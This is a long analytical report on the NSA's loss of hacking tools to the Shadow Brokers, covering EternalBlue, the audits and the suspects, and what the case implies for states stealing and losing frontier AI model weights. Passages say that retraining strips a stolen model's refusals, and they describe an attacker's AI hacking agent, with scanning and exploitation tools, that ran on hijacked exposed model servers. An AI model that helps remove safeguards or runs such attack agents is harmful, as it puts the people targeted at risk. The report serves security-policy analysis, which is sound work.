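# Theft of hacking tools from state holders, and what the Shadow Brokers case implies for stolen AI model weights

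## Stolen tools, stolen weights and the question of a second theft

Some intelligence services have lost control of software they keep for breaking into other people's computers. The best-known case became public in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US service that intercepts foreign communications. In April 2017 the group released a tool codenamed EternalBlue. Others used it in the WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June, both of which spread across the world.

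Foreign intelligence services might want the weights of frontier AI models at least as much as they want hacking tools. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the most capable AI systems of their day. If a state steals them and keeps them to itself, the rest of the world has to deal with what one state does with the model. If it can't keep them to itself, the model may spread to criminals, other governments and others, including many much weaker attackers who could never have broken into the developer themselves.

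The NSA's loss has one large limit as a precedent for stolen weights, because the NSA had made the tools it lost. That was a first theft, the taking of a capability from the organisation that made it. A state that stole weights and then lost them would suffer a re-theft, the taking of a capability from a holder that had itself stolen it. The case is therefore evidence about how well states protect secret digital capabilities, but only indirect evidence about how well they protect stolen ones. Applying it to stolen weights requires assuming that a service guards a stolen file roughly as well as its own work.

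Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, though many observers suspected Russia. If those observers were right, a state took the tools and then released them deliberately, rather than losing them through a lapse in its own security.

State theft of frontier weights is also still hypothetical. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. However, in a study of how developers could protect weights, RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

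Some people in the industry think foreign theft is quite possible. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, OpenAI staff told the company's leaders that lax controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information about its technology relatively easily. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge concerns conversations, not weights. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

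### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain access to a machine or control of it. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as its vendor, the company that would have to fix it, does not know about it. People also call an exploit that relies on such a flaw a zero-day. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, extends the idea to flaws in hardware and firmware, the software built into devices. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* gives "n-day" or "one-day" as the usual terms once the flaw is public. A patch is the vendor's correction, and it protects only machines whose owners install it.

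An attacker who has broken into a machine may leave an implant, software that keeps the access open. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human action.

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. It then loaded an implant named DoublePulsar, through which an operator could install further software. WannaCry's makers put the exploit inside a worm, so that each infected machine scanned for others to infect. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool, so by then EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day and worked only on unpatched machines.

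Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret instead of reporting them, partly because secret flaws last. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) summarised RAND research on more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40 percent of which were still unknown to the public. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the median time to develop a working exploit once a flaw was found was 22 days. A government that keeps a flaw secret can therefore hope for years of use from a few weeks of work, and anyone who steals the exploit can also hope to use it for years, provided the vendor does not find out.

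Attackers who gain access to a machine can choose what to do with it. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, gave an example in the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers put hidden entry points into 18,000 organisations through a software update. They then installed malicious software in only a little over 200 of them, and a human operator controlled each of those attacks manually. By contrast, WannaCry's makers used a tool from another intelligence service and released a worm that attacked any machine it could reach.

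### What a thief gains with a model's weights

Weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model's answers are good. In a frontier model they take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can alter the model or run it, which engineers call inference.

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, not counting talent and infrastructure. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so a thief could generate a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for under five dollars. The thief would still need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND judged this harder to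 keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them. A thief could also learn some of the methods behind the model from its weights, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close their accounts, but it can do neither with a copy on somebody else's hardware. The stolen model will still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that further training can remove those refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with tricking a model through prompts, which can produce unsafe behaviour for a while but never gives the attacker a fully unconstrained copy.

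Some developers publish their models' weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on these open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). A thief could bypass a stolen model's safeguards in the same way, though at first no one else outside the developer would have the model.

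### How a capability leaves its holder

Reports of "leaks" and "stolen hacking tools" cover several kinds of events, which differ in how many people end up with a copy. Here, a holder is any organisation that has a working copy of a tool or a set of weights.

- A first theft takes the capability from its maker. Somebody took the NSA's tools from the NSA.
- A re-theft takes it from an earlier thief. A criminal gang would commit one if it broke into an intelligence service and copied weights that the service had stolen from an American developer.
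- In a sale, a holder hands over a copy for money. The Shadow Brokers advertised an auction of NSA files in August 2016.
- A dump is a free public release. The Shadow Brokers made one on 14 April 2017, with EternalBlue in it.
- Capture in use means recording or recovering a tool when its holder uses it, without breaking into the holder. The security company Symantec did this in the summer of 2026 to the operators of an AI hacking agent.

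Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes the Symantec case. The attackers had built an agent, a program that uses an AI model for planning and carries out the steps the model chooses. They had no model of their own and used other people's, which they found by searching the internet for AI servers that anyone could reach. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one of these servers, so it could observe the attackers without entering their systems. The attackers sent the decoy their entire working prompt, with about 74 tool definitions that covered scanning for targets, exploiting common web software and controlling a network of hijacked machines. A day later, a request from a different address gave the decoy a script for secretly mining cryptocurrency.

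However, Symantec captured only instructions, not weights. An exploit has to reach the target's machine to work, so a watchful target may be able to recover it, whereas a model can stay on its holder's servers and only its output has to leave them.

A model's output still has some value to a copyist. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way since at least late 2024. Chinese officials defend the practice as a standard technique. Distillation gives the copyist less than the weights would. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*,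 notes that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A rival who distils a model gets some of its skills but not the model itself, so distillation counts here as neither a first theft nor a re-theft.

One loss can involve several of these events. The NSA's files were stolen, offered for sale and then dumped, and the dump mattered most for everyone else. A re-theft adds one more holder, who may be as secretive as the previous one, whereas a dump makes it pointless to guard the remaining copies, as RAND observes of models that anyone can download.

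### The argument in three links

The NSA's loss of its hacking tools supports a warning about stolen weights only if states lose secret digital capabilities, those capabilities reach people who do harm with them, and both points also apply to weights held by a thief.

One case is enough to show that states can lose their hacking tools, and The Cipher Brief's *The Long Arm of China’s Security Services* says that the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. It is much harder to say how often this happens. A service that has kept its tools safe makes no news, and neither does one whose tools a rival copied without anybody noticing. A count of public cases therefore doesn't give a rate of loss, and it could make states look either more or less careless than they are.

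A state that stole a model may well want to keep it to itself. Dave Banerjee, in a short post on the motives for stealing weights, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling the public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. He allows an exception for a model that nobody else offers and that performs unusually well for its cost. A lack of motive to sell makes a deliberate release less likely, but it does little to stop thieves or disloyal staff. The NSA had no wish to share EternalBlue either, yet the Shadow Brokers published it.

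The 2017 evidence of harm is strong for the public release of the tools but weak for thefts that stay secret. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers latest NSA malware leaks* reports a finding by the security firm Recorded Future that a well-known cybercriminal was offering a tutorial on the tools within three days of the April release. The Cipher Brief lists North Korea, Russia and China among the places where hackers have used EternalBlue. All of this followed from publication. If a rival intelligence service had copied the same files and kept them secret, criminals would have gained nothing, at least until that service lost control of the files too.

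The step from exploits to weights is the most open to dispute, because the two differ in size, in the hardware they need and in whether a vendor can remove the danger with a patch. There is good reason to think that criminals would use a capable model if they had one. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that open-weight models attract hackers, who can run them locally and change their settings. They also report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the hackers did not need to steal them. The finding is evidence of what people do with weights once they have them, but it does not settle whether a state would let stolen weights escape.

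Timing also makes it harder to apply the Shadow Brokers case to model weights. A second theft may come years after the first, and by then the developer will have moved on to better models. Rodriguez put a version of this objection to Nevo, who thought it depended on what one feared. He agreed that a model's age matters for economic competition between states, though even there a theft might save the thief years. His main worry was a model that someone could use to do something terrible, and such a model remains just as usable for that purpose after its developer releases a better one.

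## How the NSA built and kept its hacking tools before 2016

The tools that the Shadow Brokers published came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. TAO dates to the early 1990s and grew from several hundred people to more than 2,000, according to *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026). The agency reorganised the unit about a decade ago and renamed it Computer Network Operations, then restored the old name in the summer of 2026. People often described TAO as an "NSA inside the NSA", and a former official told Matishak that colleagues usually didn't know where on campus its hackers worked.

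TAO wrote its own software. Matishak's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (2026) reports that it fitted its tools to the networks of particular foreign targets and helped to build Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times investigation published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser in November 2017, describes a typical operation. Analysts listed the information they wanted and the computers likely to hold it, such as a Chinese official's home computer or the network of a Russian oil company. Experienced operators found a way in, and junior ones took over to extract the files. An implant could then keep sending material back for months or years, and could also tap email, alter data or launch an attack.

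The United States did this on a large scale. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents. They recorded 231 offensive cyber operations by US intelligence services in 2011, according to Slashdot's *US Mounted 231 Offensive Cyber-operations In 2011, Runs Worldwide Botnet*, which quotes the Washington Post. A $652 million project codenamed GENIE put implants on tens of thousands of computers, routers and firewalls every year. These figures aren't broken down by unit, so TAO's share is unclear.

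Outside researchers found the same software on machines it had infected. In February 2015 Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, described a group of attackers it called the Equation Group because they used so much encryption. It documented about 500 infections in at least 42 countries. Kaspersky did not say who the attackers were, but two former NSA employees told Reuters that its analysis was correct.

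### A launcher, an exploit and an implant

The files released on 14 April 2017 show how TAO's tools worked together. Snopes (2017) quotes a description of nearly 300 megabytes of material, including exploits for many versions of Windows and a framework called FuzzBunch that loaded them. FuzzBunch resembled Metasploit, a program that security testers use to launch known exploits from one place. The exploits were compiled, ready-to-run programs, so both operators and anyone who stole them could use them without understanding how they worked.

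An operator could find out which exploit would work before attacking. Check Point Research describes a companion program that sent ordinary file-sharing messages to a target, identified its version of Windows from the replies, and reported which flaws were present.

EternalBlue, one of these exploits, was used to break into a computer, and the implant DoublePulsar then maintained access. DoublePulsar ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where software has almost complete control of a computer. It accepted only three commands: one to check that it was present, one to shut it down and one to load more software. Because the exploit and the implant were separate, TAO could add a new exploit without rewriting the implant.

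The collection included tools for attacking many systems besides Windows. The first tools published attacked products from companies including Cisco Systems and Fortinet (Fortune, 2016). TAO kept its tools in kits it called "ops disks", and three of these were later among the stolen files. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the three disks held software for getting past firewalls and breaking into Windows and Linux, the other main operating system on servers.

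### How EternalBlue got in

Windows computers share files and printers using a protocol (an agreed set of messages) called Server Message Block. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows handled the protocol's first version, which Microsoft had kept so that newer machines could still communicate with older ones. Windows miscalculated the size of some incoming data and wrote more into a block of memory than the block could hold, so the excess spilled into neighbouring memory. A remote sender who chose that data carefully could run their own code on the computer without a password.

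EternalBlue could compromise a machine without any help from its user, whereas most malicious software needs the victim to open an attachment or give away a password. It only had to reach an unpatched machine with the old file-sharing service switched on. Office networks were full of these machines because the service was designed for sharing files with nearby computers. Each compromised machine could therefore be used to attack others, and an attacker could turn EternalBlue into a worm by adding code to search for more machines and repeat the attack.

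When one NSA exploit was new, the agency's operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, according to Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post article. Nothing in the exploit itself enforced this rule, so anyone outside the agency who obtained the file could use it without approval.

According to the former employees, the approval rule was meant to limit crashes. Early versions of EternalBlue often crashed the computers they attacked, and staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen" after the blue error screen that Windows shows when it fails. A crash can end an operator's access to a machine and may lead its owner to look for the cause. The rule did not reduce the number of people who had the tool.

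### "Nobody but us"

American officials justified keeping a flaw like this one secret with an idea they called "nobody but us", or NOBUS, which held that the United States could leave a weakness in place if no one else could exploit it. Ben Buchanan, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, lists several kinds of advantage behind this approach. Some are geographical, because important communications cables run through places where the United States can reach them. Some are commercial, because American companies store data from around the world and have to answer American legal demands. Others come from the NSA's mathematicians and supercomputers. The last kind is specific knowledge, such as knowledge of a software flaw that an adversary is unlikely to find.

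In Buchanan's account, adversaries could know a good deal about such capabilities without undermining the idea, as long as they could not match them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. An agency might reasonably think that few rivals could exploit it, even if they knew about it.

EternalBlue had no such protection. Using it took only an ordinary computer and a network connection, so others lacked the capability only because they didn't know about the flaw. A rival could also copy the exploit onto a memory stick, which it couldn't do with an undersea cable or a hall of supercomputers. "Nobody but us" therefore held only as long as nobody else discovered the flaw or obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it.

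RAND's finding that secret flaws tend to last for years somewhat supports the first assumption but is irrelevant to the second. Once somebody publishes an exploit, anyone can use the flaw, even if nobody else would have found it for a decade.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. From 2014, such decisions went through a White House procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

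Some staff saw how much damage losing a tool could do. The second employee feared that a target might notice the exploit during an operation and use it to strike back, rather than that someone might steal it from the agency. Such an attack would have exposed the whole US military, because an attacker with a foothold inside a network could take over everything on it.

These accounts come from anonymous people who spoke a few days after WannaCry, when hindsight may have led them to remember being more worried than they were. The NSA did not respond to the Post's questions. The nickname and the approval rule are specific enough to be fairly believable, but nobody outside the government can tell how seriously officials took the case for disclosure, or whether they ever estimated the chance of a theft. The interviews do establish that at least some people inside the agency understood the danger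 while the agency was still using the tool.

### How use multiplies copies

A service that wanted only to keep an exploit safe could lock it up and never run it. The NSA at first took a similar approach with its most sensitive documents, labelling much of TAO's work "exceptionally controlled information" and storing such material only in safes. One veteran told the New York Times that the weight of the safes eventually threatened the structure of the engineering building, so the agency changed the rules to allow locked filing cabinets.

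Developers needed copies of the hacking tools to improve them, and operators needed copies to attack targets. TAO had moved beyond Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, into an office park in Laurel, Maryland, and had further teams in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Texas. Making EternalBlue more stable must also have required running it many times on test machines with different versions of Windows. The NSA has not said how many copies existed, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser put the number of people who could have leaked the tools in the hundreds.

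TAO also worked at a fast pace and lost staff more quickly than the rest of the agency, Matishak reports, and some who left returned to Fort Meade as contractors. Other workers came from outside companies. Harold Martin, whom the FBI arrested in 2016 over a huge hoard of classified files, had worked in TAO as an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Nghia Pho, a TAO developer, took hacking tools home and put them on his own computer.

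Other copies end up abroad. Hackers who want to hide their location usually reach their target through relay servers in other countries, and they may load tools onto these servers to launch an attack from there. If an operator forgets to delete a tool, it stays on a computer that the service doesn't control, where the computer's owner or another intruder may find it. In 2022 Chinese authorities accused TAO of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University through compromised machines in 17 countries. Their investigators listed 41 tools and samples, many of them similar to those the Shadow Brokers had released. This is a rival's accusation, and China had political reasons to publicise it, but hackers of any country routinely use relays.

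Implants sit on targets' machines, where security companies can find them, and this had already caused the NSA trouble before the Shadow Brokers appeared. American officials told the New York Times that Kaspersky had searched for the agency's implants partly by using code names from the Snowden documents. TAO knew that Kaspersky could block any implant it found by updating its antivirus software, so TAO rushed to replace implants in many countries with new ones. It did not replace them all, and the agency temporarily lost a considerable flow of intelligence after Kaspersky's 2015 report. By some accounts, NSA officials were relieved that the report left out certain tools they feared the company had found.

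An exploit is harder to catch than an implant because it runs briefly and need not stay on the machine. Even so, by 2015 the NSA knew that outsiders had recovered its software from its targets. It could have reduced that risk by attacking fewer targets, but it would have collected less intelligence. EternalBlue was valuable because it worked on so many targets.

### Security after Snowden

Snowden's disclosures had also revealed a risk from the agency's own staff. By the Defense Department's count, Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from NSA systems between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the agency began a programme called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 measures against insiders who might take data. The NSA's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees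 that it had completed 34.

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), is dated 29 August 2016, sixteen days after the Shadow Brokers' first announcement. It was secret at the time, but a redacted version came out in June 2017 after the New York Times sued for it (Kahn, 2017).

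Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General's office examined seven of the 40 measures, choosing those they thought mattered most for limiting "privileged access", the extra powers that system administrators have over computers and data. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its new data centre in Utah and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They found that the NSA had carried out two of the seven measures effectively. It had set up a new system of access levels for administrators, and it had counted its administrators and taken privileges away from people who didn't need them.

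The NSA had only partly carried out two other security measures. It had introduced a rule that nobody could enter a machine room alone, but the auditors found unlocked server racks in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. It had also begun to require a second proof of identity from administrators, but not from all those who posed a high risk. Motherboard points out that a House Intelligence Committee report on Snowden had already disclosed the unlocked racks in December 2016.

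The remaining three measures had failed. The NSA had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users. It was supposed to reduce the number of these users, but the number kept rising after the agency made them reapply for access. The same happened with "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data on and off NSA systems with removable media such as memory sticks. The agency had nevertheless reported both reductions as complete. For the transfer agents, it had compared the number of new applications with an earlier estimate that its own officials admitted they could not substantiate.

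Government Executive (2017) highlights the auditors' general criticism that the NSA had no strategy or detailed plan for the programme. The agency's chief information officer accepted that it had taken a "tactical and reactionary approach", and said this was because it had to act quickly after Snowden. The NSA agreed with all of the recommendations but called its progress "a good news story", and argued that no organisation could remove the insider risk entirely. The auditors agreed with that point but did not change their findings.

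NSA employees told the New York Times that no agency could stop everyone from walking out with secrets when thousands of people go through the gates and a storage device can fit on a key ring. This argument has some force, but the audit found failures in more basic measures than exit searches, such as locking a rack or keeping a list. The auditors chose the measures and sites by judgment rather than at random, so the result of two successes out of seven can't be generalised to the whole programme. They also looked at the agency's general systems, and the published text does not show how TAO stored its exploits.

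The audit is weaker evidence about how the Shadow Brokers' tools got out, because none of the leaked files dates from after 2013. If somebody copied them that year, most of the new measures came too late to prevent it. The audit's findings about the period before the reforms are more relevant. Until the summer of 2013, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access to its systems. It also had no reliable count of its data transfer agents, because it had kept the list by hand in a file that became corrupted.

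## How the tools were lost and published, 2013 to April 2017

The Shadow Brokers published their first files in August 2016, when those files were almost three years old. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (May 2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier used time stamps and other clues to date nearly everything the group had published to around 2013. The first batch came from that autumn, and the Windows tools might be a year or so older, judging by the versions of Windows they supported. Either an outsider kept the tools secret for almost three years, or the files sat somewhere insecure for part of that time before an outsider found them.

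### From the auction to the dump

On 13 August 2016 the group posted an announcement on Pastebin, a website for sharing text, with instructions for downloading a collection of files. Anyone could open some of them. The group had encrypted the rest, about 40 percent of the data according to Fortune, and put it up for auction. It said it would stop taking bids "when we feel it is time to end" and would keep the losers' money. It also said it would publish everything if the bids added up to a million bitcoins, then worth about $568 million. By 16 August it had received about $24, and most observers thought the auction was a way to attract attention.

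Some people doubted that the files were real, but on 19 August the news site The Intercept reported that documents from Edward Snowden confirmed they were. The three-year-old exploits still worked on firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering a network. One exploit, ExtraBacon, attacked only older versions of Cisco's firewall software, but by 24 August The Hacker News, a trade news site, was reporting that a modified version could attack newer models too. WikiLeaks said it already had the archive and would publish its own copy. If that was true, more than one outside group had the files before the auction had properly begun.

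Hackett (2016) reported in *NSA-Hacking ‘Shadow Brokers’ Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks* that by 31 October the auction had drawn only 69 bids, worth just over two bitcoins in total. That day the group published a list of servers that the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for the NSA's hackers, had supposedly broken into. The list covered 49 countries, with China, Japan and Korea at the top. If it was genuine, the owners of those servers could check them for implants, and rival services could trace attacks that had passed through them.

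In January 2017 the group announced that it was leaving and published some more files. It returned on 8 April and posted the password to the encrypted files from the previous year, giving away what it had priced at a million bitcoins. The post was partly a protest against President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used.

The release of 14 April did far more damage. Besides EternalBlue and the other Windows exploits, it contained the working folder of an NSA analyst who was breaking into SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It also contained files that helped NSA operators recognise other countries' hackers. Within two weeks, attackers had used tools from this release to infect more than 200,000 computers.

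### The warning to Microsoft

The slow pace of the releases gave the NSA time to limit the damage. According to Schneier, the agency warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue months before the group released the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, so when the dump came, the company could say it had already fixed flaws that the tools exploited. Some observers guessed that the NSA had tipped Microsoft off.

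To give that warning, the NSA had to know or suspect that a particular tool was among the stolen files. Many of the published files contained operational notes and identifying information. Schneier thought that the agency's researchers could use these to work out which machines the files had come from, and so what else the thief could have reached, but they could not tell what the thief had copied. For each tool within the thief's reach, the agency therefore had to choose between warning the vendor, which meant giving up a tool that might still be secret, and keeping quiet, at the risk that the thief had copied the tool and would release it.

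The NSA seems to have known for three years that its firewall tools had been exposed, and it did not warn the companies whose products were at risk. According to an account relayed by The Hacker News, NSA officials told the FBI that a careless employee had exposed the tools and had admitted the mistake shortly afterwards. In August 2016 the companies had to write patches for exploits that anyone could already download. Microsoft's customers had a patch a month before the dump that affected them, although many had not installed it by then.

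### Tools left on a relay server

The simplest explanation of the loss is that an employee was careless. Schneier thought the first batch came from what he called a staging server, an outside server that NSA hackers use to hide their location. In his account, an operator left the tools there in 2013, and the Shadow Brokers, or whoever supplied them, broke in and copied the tools.

This fits the August 2016 release quite well, because the files came from a single season and were mostly the kind of working code an operator would need during an attack. It also fits the employee's reported admission, although The Hacker News was relaying an account of what unnamed officials had told the FBI.

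That explanation fits the later releases less well. The SWIFT folder seemed to come from an internal NSA computer that was connected to the internet. The Windows files lacked the identifying information found in the tools for routers and mail servers. Schneier concluded from these differences that the releases almost certainly came from several sources within the NSA.

If he was right, the agency had lost control of its files more than once. Any large organisation might suffer one slip by a tired operator, but several separate losses in about the same period would suggest that the NSA kept poor track of its copies. That would fit what the inspector general's auditors found in its general systems. However, one person with wide access could also have collected files from different places, so a single failure might explain the whole leak.

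### An insider

Commentators raised the possibility early that a disloyal or careless employee was behind the loss. Fortune was discussing a "second Snowden" by 23 August 2016. The journalist James Bamford and the security researcher Matt Suiche both speculated that an insider had taken the tools, possibly someone assigned to TAO.

Schneier did not think the leaker was a whistleblower. Snowden and Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked US military files in 2010, had collected documents for a time and then released them promptly, and a whistleblower would probably not have waited three years. Their documents also described what the government was doing and to whom, whereas the Shadow Brokers' material was mostly exploit code, which reveals little about either.

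A mole working for a foreign service was more plausible, but Schneier thought no country would publish a mole's material while the mole was still in danger, because it would never recruit another. He inferred that any mole must have been under arrest before the first release. That led him to two people, Harold Martin and an unnamed TAO employee.

Martin does not pass this test. The FBI arrested him on 27 August 2016 (Hackread, *Kaspersky tipped off US about the contractor who stole NSA data*), two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post. A foreign service that was protecting him would have waited to publish. The argument does not apply if somebody stole the files from Martin without his knowledge, since a thief has no reason to protect an unwitting source.

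### Harold Martin's hoard

Martin came under suspicion because of strange Twitter messages. An account linked to him wrote to two researchers at Kaspersky Lab about half an hour before the Shadow Brokers' first post, according to Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019). The writer offered to talk to "Yevgeny", presumably the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, and added "shelf life, three weeks". When the NSA's tools appeared online soon afterwards, the timing startled the researchers. They searched the internet to identify the sender, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* describes, and the company reported him to the NSA.

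The FBI found the material at Martin's home in Maryland, and the government accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of data from the agency. He faced 20 criminal charges, and Fortune (2019) wrote that he may have committed the largest theft of classified government information in history. He had supported TAO's work from 2012 to 2015, when the unit was using the tools that later leaked. By October 2016 the Washington Post was calling him the lead suspect.

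There is good evidence that Martin was not the publisher. The Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, and they signed their messages cryptographically. Signing requires a secret key, so someone other than Martin must have been able to use it. In January 2019, Axios reported that the prevailing view was that he had no part in the affair. He pleaded guilty that year to retaining national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

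The files could still have come from Martin's house. Schneier thought Martin might have given them to someone or been hacked, and he noted that the dates fit. The public indictment didn't accuse Martin of selling secrets to a foreign power, but prosecutors could convict him without alleging that. If the files did come from his house, that widens the range of suspects, because a fairly ordinary hacker might have stumbled on a contractor's private hoard, while breaking into the NSA takes great skill.

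The national security blog emptywheel (2019) suggested that the Shadow Brokers might have written the Twitter messages from Martin's account, timing them to steer investigators towards him. At the time, Twitter offered protection only through codes sent by text message, which a capable hacker could get around, but this shows only that a break-in was feasible. The theory would also mean that the group already knew who Martin was, and so perhaps what he had at home.

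Whoever wrote the messages, Martin's arrest reflects poorly on the NSA's internal security. The journalist Kim Zetter (2019) revealed in *How a Russian firm helped catch an alleged NSA data thief* that the case began with a tip from Kaspersky. Earlier public information had suggested that closer oversight inside the agency caught him. By the time of the tip, Martin had been accumulating secrets for years, and the agency apparently had not noticed. A holder that doesn't know extra copies exist cannot guard them or tell when somebody takes one.

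### Nghia Pho's home computer

Nghia Pho, the TAO developer who took hacking tools home, kept them on a home computer that ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. Antivirus software has to read a computer's files to check them, and it may send suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. It should flag an NSA exploit as suspicious.

Press reports alleged that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's antivirus software to search for classified information. According to Axios, the company might have chosen to help steal American secrets, or spies might have broken into its systems without its knowledge. Kaspersky denied that anyone had used its software in this way. The Department of Homeland Security and Congress nonetheless each banned its products from federal systems.

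Schneier's unnamed TAO employee may well have been Pho. The Washington Post had reported that the NSA discovered a second breach of its hacking tools in the summer of 2015 and that the person responsible worked for TAO. An official told the newspaper that this employee was not thought to have shared the material with another country. Schneier replied that the employee could still have done so. The official could be right and the tools could still have reached a foreign service, because Pho could have lost them unintentionally through antivirus software.

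This account may not explain the Shadow Brokers' releases, though, because no public evidence matches the files on Pho's computer to those the group published. Russian spies could have copied his tools and kept them, while the Shadow Brokers got theirs elsewhere. Chinese hackers had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, so the agency's software was already reaching outsiders by more than one route.

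### The case for a Russian operation

Suspicion fell on Russia within days of the first release. American officials blamed Russia for the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee and were deciding that summer how to respond. Snowden guessed that Russia was also behind the Shadow Brokers, and he read the release as a warning that somebody could prove the United States was responsible for attacks launched from the compromised server. A senior official told the New York Times that the release resembled the scene in *The Godfather* in which a man wakes to find the head of his favourite horse in his bed.

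In 2017, Schneier settled on Russia as the culprit by process of elimination. He argued that a state was responsible, because criminals would have used the tools to make money and random hackers would not have held on for three years to tools that half the world's intelligence agencies would want back. He thought Israel and France had the ability but would not risk angering the United States by publishing them, and that North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. The only other candidates he could think of were Russia and China, and China was then trying to improve relations with Washington.

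The process of elimination works only if the thief had to break into the NSA itself. Many more people could have taken the tools from a relay server that an operator had left exposed, or from a contractor's house. Schneier conceded this point about Martin. The three-year wait is also weaker evidence if the thief got the files late, because their time stamps show when NSA staff last worked on them, not when someone stole them.

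The group's writing is no more reliable as a clue. The group wrote in broken English full of American cultural references, and its April post objected to a strike on a base used by Russian forces. Either a Russian service or someone trying to look Russian might write this way. In 2019 David Aitel, a computer scientist who had worked at the NSA, said he doubted that anyone but the Russians knew what had happened, and that even Russian involvement was uncertain.

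Russia remains the most likely single culprit, mainly because of the timing and because it had the means and a reason to embarrass the United States. But the public evidence is circumstantial and does not show which route a Russian service would have used to get the tools out of the NSA.

### Why publish something worth more in secret?

Schneier's main doubt about the Russian theory was that the tools were "much more valuable if kept secret". A state that had them could recognise the NSA's intrusions into its own networks and use the same exploits against other countries. Publishing them let vendors fix the flaws and confirmed to the NSA that somebody had the tools. The group seemed not to care, which suggested to Schneier that it was a lone hacker or a small band. This contradicted his own argument that a state was responsible.

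The tools may have been published partly because they had already lost value. If an NSA employee reported the exposed server in 2013, the agency could have changed its methods and watched for anyone else using the tools. A thief who realised this would have had less to lose by publishing. EternalBlue is the clearest example. After Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the exploit worked on fewer machines each week, so a thief gave up much less by publishing it in April than they would have a year earlier. The firewall exploits are a problem for this explanation, because the firewall vendors had no patches ready when the group released them.

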